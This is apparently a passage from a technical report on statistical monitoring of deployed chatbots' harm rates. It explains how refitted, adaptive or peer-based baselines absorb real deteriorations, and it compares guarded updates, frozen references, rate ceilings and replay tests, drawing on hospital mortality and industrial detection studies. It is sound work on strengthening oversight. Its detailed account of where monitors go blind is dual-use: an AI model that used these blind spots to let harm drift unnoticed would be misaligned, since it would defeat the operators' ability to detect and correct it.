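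## Why can refitting the risk model hide a real deterioration?

Refitting an outdated risk model makes the harm rate in recent data the new baseline. If the AI system got worse during that period, the refit raises the expected risks to match and O/E returns to 1, which hides the deterioration. Fitting the model more carefully does not help, because an analyst cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the system got worse or the requests got harder.

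### One level, two causes

The risk model's log-odds of harm consist of a level, which is the constant term, and the effects of the measured features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = level + effects of the measured features

Two things can raise the level after the first fit. The system can get worse at handling any given request, which adds an amount s. The requests can also get harder in a way that no feature records, which adds an amount d:

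new level = old level + s + d

The chart's data are each request's features and whether harm occurred. The probability of those data depends on s and d only through their sum. If the odds of harm have doubled, s + d is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. That sum fits a system with twice the odds of harm on the same requests, an unchanged system with requests that double the odds, or a system with three times the odds and requests that lower them by a third. This means s and d are not separately identifiable. Grading more requests would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the sum is s and how much is d.

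In the earlier example, a classifier labels requests only as "chemistry". Ordinary chemistry questions lead to harm 10 times per 100,000, and questions from people looking for poisons 100 times. The second group makes up 10% of requests, so the overall rate is 19 per 100,000. Later the overall rate rises to 38. Both groups' risks may have doubled, or the share of requests from people looking for poisons may have risen from 10% to 31% while the system stayed the same. The operator's records would look the same in both cases. A refit would set the expected rate for chemistry to 38 either way, which would hide the deterioration if the risks had doubled.

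An operator has to make an assumption about d or s to interpret a lasting excess. Keeping the risk model fixed means assuming that d is zero and counting every lasting excess as a deterioration, while refitting it means assuming that s is zero and counting every lasting excess as harder traffic. The operator can't check either assumption against the chart's own data.

A full refit can also attribute harm caused by a fault in the system to a feature of the requests. Suppose an update weakens a chatbot's refusals in languages other than English, and harm in those languages rises from 10 to 50 per 100,000 requests. The refitted model gives those languages a higher coefficient, so the chart then deducts five times as much expected harm for each such request.

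### A sudden deterioration

Suppose harm doubles overnight and the next refit uses a sample in which a share f of the requests came after the change. The fitted rate is then 1 + f times the old one, and the chart compares the doubled harm with that:

apparent O/E = 2 / (1 + f)

A chart tuned to detect a doubling loses its upward drift when O/E falls below 1.44, which happens once f exceeds 39%. The table uses the same approximate run-length formula as before, with R = 2, a limit of 4.5 and an original rate of 10 per 100,000. It assumes that the running sum restarts at zero after the refit.

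| Share of the sample from after the change | Fitted rate per 100,000 | Apparent O/E | Requests until a signal | Extra harmful outputs by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.00 | 91,000 | 9 |
| 10% | 11 | 1.82 | 109,000 | 11 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 1.60 | 150,000 | 15 |
| 39% | 13.9 | 1.44 | 210,000 | 21 |
| 50% | 15 | 1.33 | 290,000 | 29 |
| 75% | 17.5 | 1.14 | 620,000 | 62 |
| 100% | 20 | 1.00 | 1.4 million | 140 |

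A small share of contaminated data in the baseline has little effect on detection. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, found this in simulation. Ross's method calculates the probability that a process is in control and signals when that probability drops too low. The simulated process failed at a rate of 10 in its normal state and 40 in its bad state, and the baseline came from 50 past observations. When each past observation had a 5% chance of coming from the bad state, the mean delay in detecting the first deterioration rose from 6.57 to 6.92 observations. At 10%, it rose to 7.23. The method missed no deterioration in 1,000 simulated sequences for each setting.

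Ross warns that this is not guaranteed in general. The percentages also overstate how much bad data the baseline contained, because they are shares of failures, which come four times as fast in the bad state. When 10% of the failures come from the bad state, that state takes up only about 3% of the time covered. The baseline rate ended up about 8% too high, whereas the deterioration raised the rate by 300%. An operator whose fitting window includes several bad weeks would overestimate the baseline by far more.

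The size of f depends mostly on what happens before the refit. With an accurate model, the chart signals a doubling after about 9 expected events. If the fitting sample covers 100 expected events, only about 9% of it comes from after the change when the chart signals, so an operator who investigates the alarm and excludes the affected data loses little. An operator who responds to the alarm by assuming the model is out of date and refitting it to the most recent data can push f close to 100%.

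Refitting is more likely to hide a deterioration when the harm is rare. A sample the size of OpenAI's would contain only about 26 unsafe answers on self-harm, and a chart with a suitably raised limit needs about 20 expected events to detect a doubling. If the operator refits on a rolling window of the same size, about three quarters of the window will come from after the change by the time the chart is due to signal. Frequent refits would probably prevent the signal altogether.

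Refitting can also hide small deteriorations, because they take longer to detect and more of the refitting window then comes from after the rise. If the harm rate rises by a factor m and a fraction f of the window comes from after the rise, the apparent O/E after refitting is m / (1 + (m − 1)f). A chart tuned to doublings takes about 79 expected events to signal a 20% rise. By then, 79% of a 100-event window comes from after the rise, and a refit would lower O/E from 1.2 to 1.04. The chart isn't designed to react quickly to a 20% rise, but four such rises in a row, each followed by a refit, more than double the harm rate.

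### A slow deterioration

Suppose the harm rate grows by 2% a month and the operator refits the risk model every month on the previous month's data. The chart then compares each month's rate with the previous month's, so O/E stays at 1.02 even though the rate doubles in 35 months (1.02^35 = 2.00).

A longer fitting window helps a little because it compares current results with older data. The last column below comes from the run-length formula for R = 2 and a limit of 4.5.

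| Data used for each monthly refit | O/E in every month | Alarms, relative to the planned number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Last 3 months | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| Last 6 months | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| Last 12 months | 1.13 | 2.4 |

None of these charts has an upward drift at any point in the 35 months. They produce somewhat more alarms than planned, and an investigator who looks into one finds a system about as harmful as it was the month before. The sum would tend to climb only if harm grew by about 6% a month with a 12-month window, or 44% a month with a one-month window. With a fixed baseline, it would have tended to climb after about 18 months of 2% monthly growth.

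In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated an AI agent whose behaviour drifted in this gradual way. The agent chose among six tools, and over 250 steps the share of safe tools fell from 75% to 15%. One detector compared the agent's recent choices with the agent's own history, using a moving 30-step window. Its score rose to 0.388 at step 261 and then fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its starting behaviour. Fernandez attributes the fall to the reference adapting to the drift. A second score, measured against a reference frozen after the first 50 steps, kept growing.

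This evidence is weak because the tool choices were simulated, the result comes from a single random seed, and the fall covers only 38 steps, so chance may account for part of it. The moving-reference score also ended above the frozen-reference score in two of the three scenarios, though the two scores have different scales. Fernandez's run does show the score weakening while the drift continues, as the arithmetic above predicts for any reference that follows the system. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for harm rates.

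### Yearly re-basing in English hospitals

English hospital statistics have used regular refits for years. A standardised mortality ratio is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by 100, so a hospital with as many deaths as expected scores 100. Re-basing recalculates the expected deaths from newer data, which brings the national average back to 100.

Imperial College London's national alert system has run risk-adjusted CUSUMs on 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007. Each year the team sets a new base level and updates the risk adjustment using the latest ten years of data, because deaths in hospital have been falling for a long time (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*).

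Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, show how much change yearly recalibration can hide. They did not make a direct comparison with the widely used Dr Foster ratios, because recalibrating every year would mask changes in the expected death rate. To find out whether hospital deaths had really fallen, they instead fitted one set of risk weights to all admissions to general hospitals from April 2005 to September 2010. With these fixed weights, the national ratio fell from 112 to 85, a drop of 24%. If the ratio had been recalibrated every year, it would have been about 100 throughout.

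Re-basing also changes what a single hospital's figure means. If a hospital started at the national average and its death rate and patient mix stayed the same over those five years, its re-based ratio would have climbed from 100 to about 132, because death rates elsewhere fell. If national mortality had instead risen by a quarter, a hospital that got worse at the same pace would have stayed at 100.

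Jacques and colleagues measured the total change but could not fully divide it into causes. The death rate fell by 15% and the expected rate rose by 15%. The expected rate rose partly because the share of patients with other recorded illnesses went from 26% to 35%, which they think mostly reflects more thorough record-keeping. When they removed those illnesses from the model, the fall in the ratio shrank from 24% to 18%. Mortality in the general population also fell by about 10% over the period, so a patient of a given age was probably less likely to die wherever they were treated. They conclude that part of the improvement came from better care, part from coding, and the rest from other real or artificial effects. Even data on millions of admissions a year did not solve the s and d problem.

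The Steering Group for the National Review of the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio concluded in its *Report from the Steering Group for the National Review* (2010) that a single hospital's high ratio might reflect poor care, local arrangements for treating the dying, or the way the hospital codes its records. Coding also affected trends over time. Hospitals recorded palliative care so differently that the group recommended not adjusting for it until there was common guidance. If a hospital labels more of its patients as dying, a model that adjusts for the label expects more deaths, and the ratio falls even if the number of deaths stays the same.

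Published figures can be hard to interpret when the base changes. *Mortality rate falls at George Eliot*, in the health managers' trade journal HSJ, reports that one hospital's death rate fell after the Dr Foster measure was re-based. When national mortality is falling, a new base level alone should raise a hospital's ratio. The new weights may have suited this hospital's patients better, or its care may have improved by more than the average, but we can't tell which from the ratio.

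Cecil and colleagues tested whether re-basing had affected their study of death rates before and after 172 alerts. Adding the financial year to the analysis made no difference, which is reassuring about the trends around those alerts. But the study included only hospitals that had triggered an alert, so it could not detect deteriorations that re-basing had kept from triggering one.

### Comparing with peers

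The expected deaths in these ratios are based on data from all hospitals together. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), which covers 2025, still bases them on average figures for England. A decline at one hospital barely changes this kind of baseline, so the hospital's ratio still shows it. Imperial's system monitors about 135 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals). If one trust of average size doubled its death rate, the national average would rise by less than 1%, and the trust's O/E would be 1.99.

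Stafford Hospital is the best-known example. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* gives the trust's mortality ratio for emergency patients as 127 to 145 between 2005 and 2008, against a national baseline of 100, and reports that it had been above the baseline since 2003. According to Cecil and colleagues, an alert from the Imperial system was critical in triggering the first investigation, which found severe failings in emergency care. If the trust had used a baseline refitted to its own past patients, an excess of a quarter or more would have counted as normal.

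If care gets worse at every hospital, refitting the model raises the baseline too. If a share q of the peer group doubles its harm rate, each affected member has an apparent O/E of 2 / (1 + q), the same formula as for a contaminated sample. When q is 100%, every ratio is unchanged. Jacques and colleagues make a related criticism of the SHMI. Health officials described it as a tool for monitoring hospitals, but because its weights were recalculated every quarter, it could only compare hospitals with one another. Jacques and colleagues recommended a rolling comparison of two consecutive years to find hospitals that were getting worse.

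Many AI products can depend on one model, so they are likely to deteriorate together. Suppose an operator runs ten equally busy products and moves four of them to a new release that doubles the harm rate. Compared with the average of all ten, the four have an O/E of 1.43, just too low for the sum to climb. The six products on the old model have an O/E of 0.71 and seem to have improved. When the release reaches all ten, each product's O/E returns to 1, even though its harm rate has doubled.

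### Why operators refit anyway

Keeping the first model forever also has a drawback. If requests get harder by 2% a month while the system stays the same, then after 20 months a chart planned for four false alarms a year will produce them at a rate of about 44 a year. Staff who have closed dozens of such alarms without finding a fault will probably close the next one too, even if the system has deteriorated. Cecil and colleagues report that the designers of the Imperial system focused on suppressing false alarms because large numbers of them would erode confidence in the tool. The designers set each chart's limit for a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. But there were more than 16,000 charts, and Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone may have caused about a fifth of the 255 alerts between 2011 and 2013.

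Refitting also restores the sensitivity that a chart with an outdated baseline loses when harm is falling. Ross still keeps the baseline fixed throughout live monitoring, because refitting on new observations could change what counts as in control. That works for a process with a stable normal state, such as a machine that returns to its old settings after a repair. A chatbot whose users and topics keep changing has no such state, so its operator has to refit at some point. Delaying or pausing updates can keep some of the bad data out of the refit, and replaying stored requests through the current system can help separate s from d.

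A refit that raises the expected risks deserves more suspicion than one that lowers them, because it makes the chart more lenient. But a refit that lowers them can also hide a fault. Suppose requests become 40% easier while the system becomes 25% worse. Harm falls to 75% of its old rate, and the refit records this as an improvement. When the harder requests return, harm rises to 125% of the original rate, O/E is 1.67, and the chart signals. The alarm is justified, but only the traffic has changed recently, so an investigator who looks for a recent fault in the system will not find one.

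## Which updating rules protect the baseline using the chart's own data?

An updating rule can protect the baseline from a sudden, large deterioration, but it gives little protection against a small or slow one. Most such rules pause updates while recent data look abnormal, and a 20% rise in harm looks too much like chance to trigger a pause. To detect slow rises, the operator also needs a fixed reference, such as a frozen level of risk or a ceiling on the harm rate.

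### Fixed and adaptive baselines

A fixed baseline keeps its Phase I estimates for as long as the chart runs. An adaptive baseline adds every new observation that did not cause a signal. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, treat the two as opposite extremes of a trade-off between variance and bias. Adding observations reduces variance, the chance error that comes from a limited sample, but it increases bias once data from a deteriorated process enter the estimates.

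For example, a Phase I sample with 26 harmful events estimates the harm rate with a relative error of about 20%. A fixed baseline keeps that error indefinitely. Updating the baseline with another 100 in-control events reduces the error to about 9%, but the same updating rule would also add events from a deteriorated system.

An adaptive chart therefore has a limited time to catch a deterioration. Capizzi and Zago (2022), in *Implementation of self-starting monitoring schemes based on online parameter learning*, call this period the "window of opportunity" and note that charts miss more shifts when they are small or come early in monitoring. For harm charts with R = 2, the table gives the time, measured in expected events at the original harm rate, until the adaptive baseline has absorbed so much of the rise that O/E falls to 1.44 and the running sum stops climbing. The figures are calculated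 from the dilution formula for refitted baselines and do not come from a published study.

| Harmful events in the baseline when harm rises | Time available after a 50% rise | Time available after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 9 | 63 |
| 400 | 35 | 252 |

With a fixed, accurate baseline and a limit of 4.5, the chart needs about 25 expected events to detect a 50% rise and 9 to detect a doubling. A chart with an adaptive baseline of 100 events would usually detect the doubling but miss the 50% rise. With a baseline of 26 events, the operator would need the higher limit that allows for estimation error, and the chart would take about 20 expected events to detect a doubling, more than the 16 available.

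### Waiting until the data look normal

Cautious learning updates the baseline only when recent data give no sign of trouble. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020) proposed it in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* because widening the control limit, the usual protection against estimation error, makes real changes harder to detect. If the baseline estimate improves during monitoring, the limit can be lowered again. They report that delaying updates this way makes in-control run lengths vary less from chart to chart and significantly improves detection.

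Their charts track a normally distributed measurement. After each observation, the rule works as follows:

1. Take the d observations collected since the last update.
2. Calculate how far each one lies from the estimated mean, in estimated standard deviations, and square the result.
3. Add up the squares.
4. If the total is below A × d − B, update the mean, the standard deviation and the control limit using the new data. Otherwise wait for the next observation.

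Capizzi and Masarotto suggest A = 1.5 and B = 50. While the process is in control, each square averages about 1, so the total grows by about 1 per observation and the allowance by 1.5. The allowance starts 50 behind and catches up after about 100 observations. If the mean has shifted by δ standard deviations, each square averages 1 + δ², and the expected wait before the first update becomes

B / (A − 1 − δ²)

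Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, derived this waiting time and found that the suggested settings often fail for small shifts. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the wait is 200 observations. A Shewhart chart, which signals when a single observation falls outside its limits, takes 202 observations on average to detect such a shift if its in-control ARL is 500, so the update tends to come just before the alarm. In simulations with 50 Phase I observations and a target ARL of 370, more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated on shifted data before they signalled. Under the formula, only shifts above about 0.71 standard deviations prevent updates indefinitely, and only if the Phase I estimates are accurate.

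Including some bad data in the baseline did not always make the charts worse. Huberts and colleagues give the example of a baseline of 50 observations followed by 115 with a small upward shift of 0.25 standard deviations. Updating on all 165 raises the estimated mean by about 0.17 standard deviations, but the larger sample allows a smaller safety margin, which falls from 3.61 to 3.26 standard deviations. The upper limit is then roughly 3.45 instead of 3.61, so the contaminated chart detects the shift more easily than the one that never updated.

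This benefit shrinks as Phase I grows. With 250 observations, quick updating still helped Shewhart charts detect the smallest shift, but for shifts above half a standard deviation the best setting hardly updated. With 500, updating often made charts worse, and Huberts and colleagues advise operators to consider whether they still need it. The benefit probably depends on how large the estimation error is compared with the shift. A mean based on 50 observations has an error of 0.14 standard deviations, more than half the shift in the example. A harm rate based on 26 events has an error of 20%, which is as large as a 20% rise but only a fifth of a doubling. If the same relationship holds for harm charts, contaminated updates would rarely help one designed to detect doublings.

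Huberts and colleagues also tested the rule on 340 measurements of the torque applied to bolts in truck engines. The first 102 formed the baseline, and the torque shifted shortly after measurement 200. With A = 1.5 and B = 50, the chart never updated and signalled at measurement 255. With A = 2 and B = 30.4, which follow the paper's rules of thumb for small shifts, it updated several times before the shift and signalled around measurement 220. The first settings were expected to allow an update after about 100 monitored measurements, almost exactly when the torque changed. A later shift might have favoured them more, so this single series is weak evidence for either choice.

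After a signal, Huberts and colleagues consider updating safe if investigators can identify the bad observations and remove them. If investigators can't tell a false alarm from a real one, updating is often inadvisable.

### Using the chart's own sum to pause updates

Zago and Capizzi use the chart's statistic to decide when to update the baseline. Their rule makes updates less likely when the process is probably out of control and more frequent when nothing suggests that it is. In their simulations, it detected small and early shifts better than a fully adaptive baseline and performed about as well for large or late ones. A summary page, Zago and Capizzi (2023), *Cautious learning*, reverses the condition, with updates when the statistic is above zero and a pause when it equals zero. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the article and there is least evidence of trouble when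 the statistic is zero.

The equivalent for a risk-adjusted CUSUM would be to update the baseline only when the running sum is at zero. Each update has to use all the data collected since the last one, including requests that arrived while the sum was above zero. Every harmful output raises the sum, so discarding those periods would remove nearly every harmful event and leave a baseline close to zero.

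The effect of this rule follows from the scoring formula, but the published tests of cautious learning used normal measurements and Poisson counts, not harm charts. With R = 2 and rare harms, an in-control chart is at zero for about 31% of its expected events. If the harm rate doubles, the sum has an even chance of never returning each time it leaves zero, so on average the baseline takes in about three expected events of bad data before updates stop. After a 20% rise, the sum is still at zero about 17% of the time, so updates continue with short delays and the baseline absorbs nearly the whole rise. Updates can stop permanently only if O/E is above 1.44, and just above that value the sum still returns to zero many times.

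### Guarded references in industrial control

A comparison on industrial data shows how differently the same pause can work from one detector to another. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, studied detectors that look for cyberattacks on water plants and other industrial systems. Each detector measures how far current readings are from its predictions and compares the size of that gap with a reference, which holds the average gap and its usual variation in normal operation. They tried three ways of maintaining the reference:

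- The fixed reference came from normal training data and never changed.
- The rolling reference was refitted every hour on 12 hours of data that ended an hour earlier.
- The guarded reference followed the same schedule but skipped a refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings had exceeded an alarm threshold. After 24 skipped refits in a row, the rule allowed one anyway.

The table shows AUC on data from a water treatment testbed. AUC is the probability that a moment during an attack scores higher than a normal moment, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

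| Detector | Fixed | Rolling | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

Rolling updates hurt all five detectors, partly because the recording contains a ten-hour attack that can fill most of a 12-hour fitting period. Adding the guard more than made up the loss for FuSAGNet. GeCo and TranAD had the same results to three decimals with and without the guard, which suggests that it rarely or never paused a refit at a useful time. GeCo had been a good detector but ended up close to chance. The guard relies on alarms to pause refits, and GeCo with its guarded reference flagged only 5.2% of attack moments, too few to keep the attack out of the fitting data.

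Updating helped only where the old reference had clearly stopped fitting. Shi and colleagues checked 15 combinations of detector and data set for typical readings far above the level expected under the reference. Updating lowered AUC in all eight combinations without such readings and raised it in four of the seven with them. Guarded updates for only those seven gave an average AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating.

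The screen is a limited guide for harm charts. It used the whole recording, including data from after an operator would have had to decide whether to update. It also didn't transfer well to a chemical plant that works in short batches, where only 5 of the 17 recordings marked for updating improved. A long attack can raise the screening measure just as drift does. An operator who applied a similar screen to harm rates would update whenever O/E had risen a lot, which is also when a deterioration is most likely.

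### What a delay buys

An operator can also leave a fixed gap between the data in the baseline and the present. Suppose the baseline covers L months of data that ended G months ago. Its average request is then G + L/2 months old. If harm grows at a rate g per month, the chart sees

O/E ≈ exp(g × (G + L/2))

At 2% a month, the sum of a chart designed to detect a doubling tends to climb only if G + L/2 exceeds about 18.5 months, because 1.02^18.5 is 1.44. The table shows the effect of different gaps for a six-month baseline that the operator moves forward continuously, again with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5.

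| Gap G | Average age of the baseline | O/E at 2% growth a month | Alarms, relative to the planned number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1.13 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.20 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.35 | 6.7 |
| 15.5 months | 18.5 months | 1.44 | 9.4 |

The usual gap of a few weeks does little against slow growth. Even a six-month gap leaves O/E at 1.2, where alarms come several times as often as planned but the sum doesn't climb steadily. No single alarm would look like strong evidence, so the operator would have to notice that alarms have become more frequent.

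A gap works much better against a sudden rise. The baseline contains no data from after the change for the first G months, so the gap must be long enough for the chart to signal and for investigators to respond. For a service with 10 expected events a month, the chart would need about one month to detect a doubling but about eight months to detect a 20% rise.

The drawback is that the baseline is always out of date by the same amount. Traffic that gets harder by 2% a month produces the same alarms shown in the table, even if the system hasn't changed. If harm falls by 2% a month instead, a baseline with an average age of 18.5 months gives an O/E of 0.69, so even a doubling of harm would not make the sum climb. A gap long enough to reveal slow growth would therefore mask a sudden deterioration during steady improvement.

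### Updating the feature effects but not the standard

Refitting a risk model changes two things at once: the effects of the features and the overall level of risk. Steiner and MacKay (2014), in *Monitoring risk-adjusted medical outcomes allowing for changes over time*, separate them. They write the log-odds of death for a patient with Parsonnet score x as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_t + β (x − x₀)

Here x₀ is the score of a "standard" patient, set at the median, 7. The level α_t gives that patient's risk at time t, and β is the effect of each extra point on the score. The method estimates β from all the data with equal weights, on the assumption that it doesn't change. It estimates α_t with weights that fall by 1% for each operation further back, so that α_t reflects recent performance. The chart plots the standard patient's estimated risk with a 95% confidence band and compares it with a fixed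 standard of 4.1%, that patient's risk under the 1992–93 model.

In this design, a new estimate of β can change the rate expected for high-risk patients relative to low-risk ones, but the 4.1% standard stays fixed. A lasting deterioration therefore still shows as a gap between the level and the standard, whereas an ordinary refit would move the standard along with the data.

Steiner and MacKay applied the method to Surgeon 2 at the UK cardiac centre, who performed 330 operations between January 1994 and August 1996. They included the surgeon's 287 operations from the previous two years as history. At the start of 1994, the latest operation had a weight of 3.05 and the first one from 1992 had a weight of 0.17.

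With β fixed at 0.077, the value for the whole centre, the estimated risk began to rise around the middle of 1995. The whole confidence band first lay above the 4.1% standard after the death of patient 218, in September 1995. When Steiner and MacKay instead re-estimated β after every operation, using only this surgeon's patients, β was between 0.056 and 0.064, and the confidence band was wider because it included the uncertainty in β. The whole band first lay above 4.1% at patient 235, in November 1995. With this version, the surgeon's estimated risk for a standard patient at the end of the series was 10.2%, about two and a half times the standard. Updating the feature effects therefore delayed the finding by 17 operations.

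As in a full refit, β can absorb a fault that affects only one group of requests, such as weaker refusals in languages other than English, so the chart misses it. An operator can reduce this risk by plotting a separate level for each large group, though each group then needs enough harmful events. Harder requests may also raise the level even if the system has not become worse.

The estimated risk also lags behind changes in the true level, because older outcomes still count. In Steiner and MacKay's simulations, it was nearly unbiased when the true level was constant but biased when the level was changing. Weighting recent outcomes more heavily would reduce the lag but widen the band. For the surgeon, a 1% decay gives the precision of about 200 operations, or roughly 13 deaths at the centre's average death rate. For a chatbot with 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, basing each estimate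 on 100 events would require the equivalent of a million requests, or a decay of about 0.0002% per request.

Steiner and MacKay also note that their chart has no control limits, and nobody has set the 95% band to give a chosen ARL. They call for further evaluation before anyone uses the chart to make decisions. It would be more conservative to keep the CUSUM as the alarm, hold its expected risk for a standard request fixed, and update only the feature effects.

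### Frozen and moving references side by side

An operator can run two charts on the same outcomes, one with a baseline frozen from the first Phase I and one with a baseline they refit regularly. The frozen chart measures total change since the start, while the moving chart measures recent change. The meaning of a signal on one chart depends on whether the other also signals.

| Frozen chart | Moving chart | Most likely explanation |
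|---|---|---|
| Signals | Signals | A recent, sudden rise above the original level |
| Signals | Silent | A slow rise, or an old one that the moving baseline has absorbed |
| Silent | Signals | A sudden rise that follows an improvement |
| Silent | Silent | No large change, or one too small for either chart |

The earlier example of a filter that halves harm and later fails silently belongs in the third row, and harm that grows by 2% a month belongs in the second. Fernandez's single simulated run resembled the second row.

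Two charts can produce up to twice as many false alarms as one. Raising both limits by 0.69 roughly restores the planned number, and the extra delay is small for most services.

The frozen chart is useful only while its reference describes comparable conditions. *Q-TRACE* (Chongder, 2026) tested monitors for eavesdropping on quantum communication links, using an IBM quantum processor to imitate the links. When the reference data came from different operating conditions, every monitor raised alarms on links without an eavesdropper. With a reference from matching conditions, Chongder's monitor detected the eavesdropper in all 14 attacked cases and raised no alarm in the 66 cases without one. The test did not measure what a pair of references adds.

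The same will eventually happen to a harm chart whose traffic keeps getting harder, and the frozen chart will then give no further information until somebody replaces its baseline. The people who approve updates decide whether to replace it.

### A ceiling on the harm rate

The simplest protection against absorption is a limit that doesn't depend on any risk model. An operator might decide, for instance, that harmful outputs must never exceed 20 per 100,000 requests, whatever users ask. Refitting the risk model can't raise this limit, so a chatbot whose rate starts at 10 and rises by 2% a month will reach it after 35 months, even if the operator refits every month.

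A ceiling on the raw harm rate limits how much harm a series of refits can add to the baseline in total. It cannot replace the adjusted chart, because the raw rate also changes with the request mix and the ceiling allows harm to double before it reacts.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a way to check such a ceiling with few human labels. The ceiling is the error rate before deployment plus a tolerance. At each step in the experiments, a person labelled one output and another AI model labelled 15 more. The method then estimates the error rate as

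model's rate on the 15 + (human rate − model's rate on the human-labelled output)

The last two terms correct the labelling model's mistakes. Each correction is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many steps, so the estimate is unbiased even if the labelling model is poor. The published version also weights the model's labels according to how well they have agreed with the human labels. An alarm sounds when a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since the start exceeds an upper bound on the ceiling. The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check for an alarm after every step without raising the chance of a false one above the chosen level.

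In the question-answering experiment, the true average crossed the ceiling at step 280. The method signalled at about step 500, and a monitor using only the human labels signalled at about step 530. Each step uses one human label, so the method needed about 30 fewer. The average time to alarm was shorter with a better labelling model, at about 509 steps with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 450 with GPT-4.1.

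The average harm rate since the start is a poor measure for a service that has run for a long time. If the ceiling is 1.5 times the original rate, and the rate doubles after 12 months at its original level, the average will take another 12 months to reach the ceiling. Restarting the average every few months would fix this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Rare harms are a harder problem, and the experiments did not cover them. If 10 in every 100,000 outputs are harmful, a person labelling outputs at random would find about one in every 10,000. If the labelling model also wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, its count will be twice the true number, and the person would again need about 10,000 labels to find one of those mistakes. Having people review everything the model flags would take less work, about 200 items per million outputs. That would remove the false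 flags, but the operator would still need a large random sample to find the harmful outputs the model missed.

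## What evidence from outside the chart separates a change in the traffic from a change in the system?

The most useful evidence is the harm rate the old system would have on today's requests. An operator can measure it by replaying a sample of current requests on the old version, or by leaving some users on that version. Re-running a fixed set of old requests on each new release takes fewer resources, but it tests the system only on past traffic. Harms are so rare that each comparison can require hundreds of thousands of graded outputs, and changing the harm classifier between measurements can invalidate the comparison.

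### The missing rate

Write r(m, t) for the harm rate of system m on the traffic of period t. An operator already has r(old, then) from Phase I and r(new, now) from live monitoring. The change between them splits into two parts:

r(new, now) − r(old, then) = [r(new, now) − r(old, now)] + [r(old, now) − r(old, then)]

The difference r(new, now) − r(old, now) compares the two systems on the same requests, so it measures the effect of the change in the system. The difference r(old, now) − r(old, then) compares the old system's results on requests from two periods, so it measures the effect of the change in traffic. Suppose harm has risen from 1.0 to 1.8 per 10,000 requests, and the old system would produce 1.4 per 10,000 on today's requests. The change in the system then accounts for 0.4 of the rise, and the change in traffic accounts for the other 0.4.

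The risk model's expected rate estimates r(old, now) from the features of the requests. If the expected rate is 1.2, a replay gives 1.4, and the observed rate is 1.8, the O/E of 1.5 is the product of two ratios. The model understates the risk of today's requests by a factor of 1.17 (1.4/1.2), and the new system is 1.29 times as harmful as the old one (1.8/1.4). The operator can raise the expected risks by 17% and leave the 29% increase for the chart to detect, whereas an ordinary refit would adjust for both.

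The split depends on which traffic the operator uses to compare the systems. Suppose the new system would have produced 1.2 harms per 10,000 on the old requests:

| Harms per 10,000 requests | Old traffic | Current traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| New system | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The new system is 20% worse on old requests and 29% worse on current ones, because it handles some of the newer requests especially badly. Both figures are correct, but the 29% reflects what current users experience.

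Features of the requests alone can't supply the missing rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, took a model that predicts income from Californian census records and applied it to records from Washington, DC and South Dakota. Both sets differed from the Californian records by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses input shifts only to decide when to request more labels, never to raise an alarm. An operator could use the same signal to decide when to start a replay, but in Cao's experiments harmless shifts made the monitor request almost every label.

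### Replaying requests

To replay traffic, the operator draws a random sample of recent conversations, deletes the last reply, has the old version write a new one, and grades it. The operator could compare these replies with the new version's existing live replies, but this is risky because a replay never reproduces live conditions exactly. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replays of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic missed its live harm rates by a median factor of 1.2. With an error of that size, the old system's 1.4 could be anywhere from 1.17 to 1.68, and the part of the rise due to the system could be anywhere from 0.63 down to 0.12.

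Running both versions on the same conversations removes the errors that affect them equally. For the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same GPT-5.5 conversations. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, and no other category changed significantly. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false finding in each category and did not correct for testing several, so with about ten categories, one such change could easily be due to chance.

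Replays can still contain errors that affect the two versions differently. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the replays showed more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its step for removing personal details was causing more false positives for one model than for the other.

Replays also cover only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, developers using the API, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. If harm is rising in the excluded traffic, a replay will miss it.

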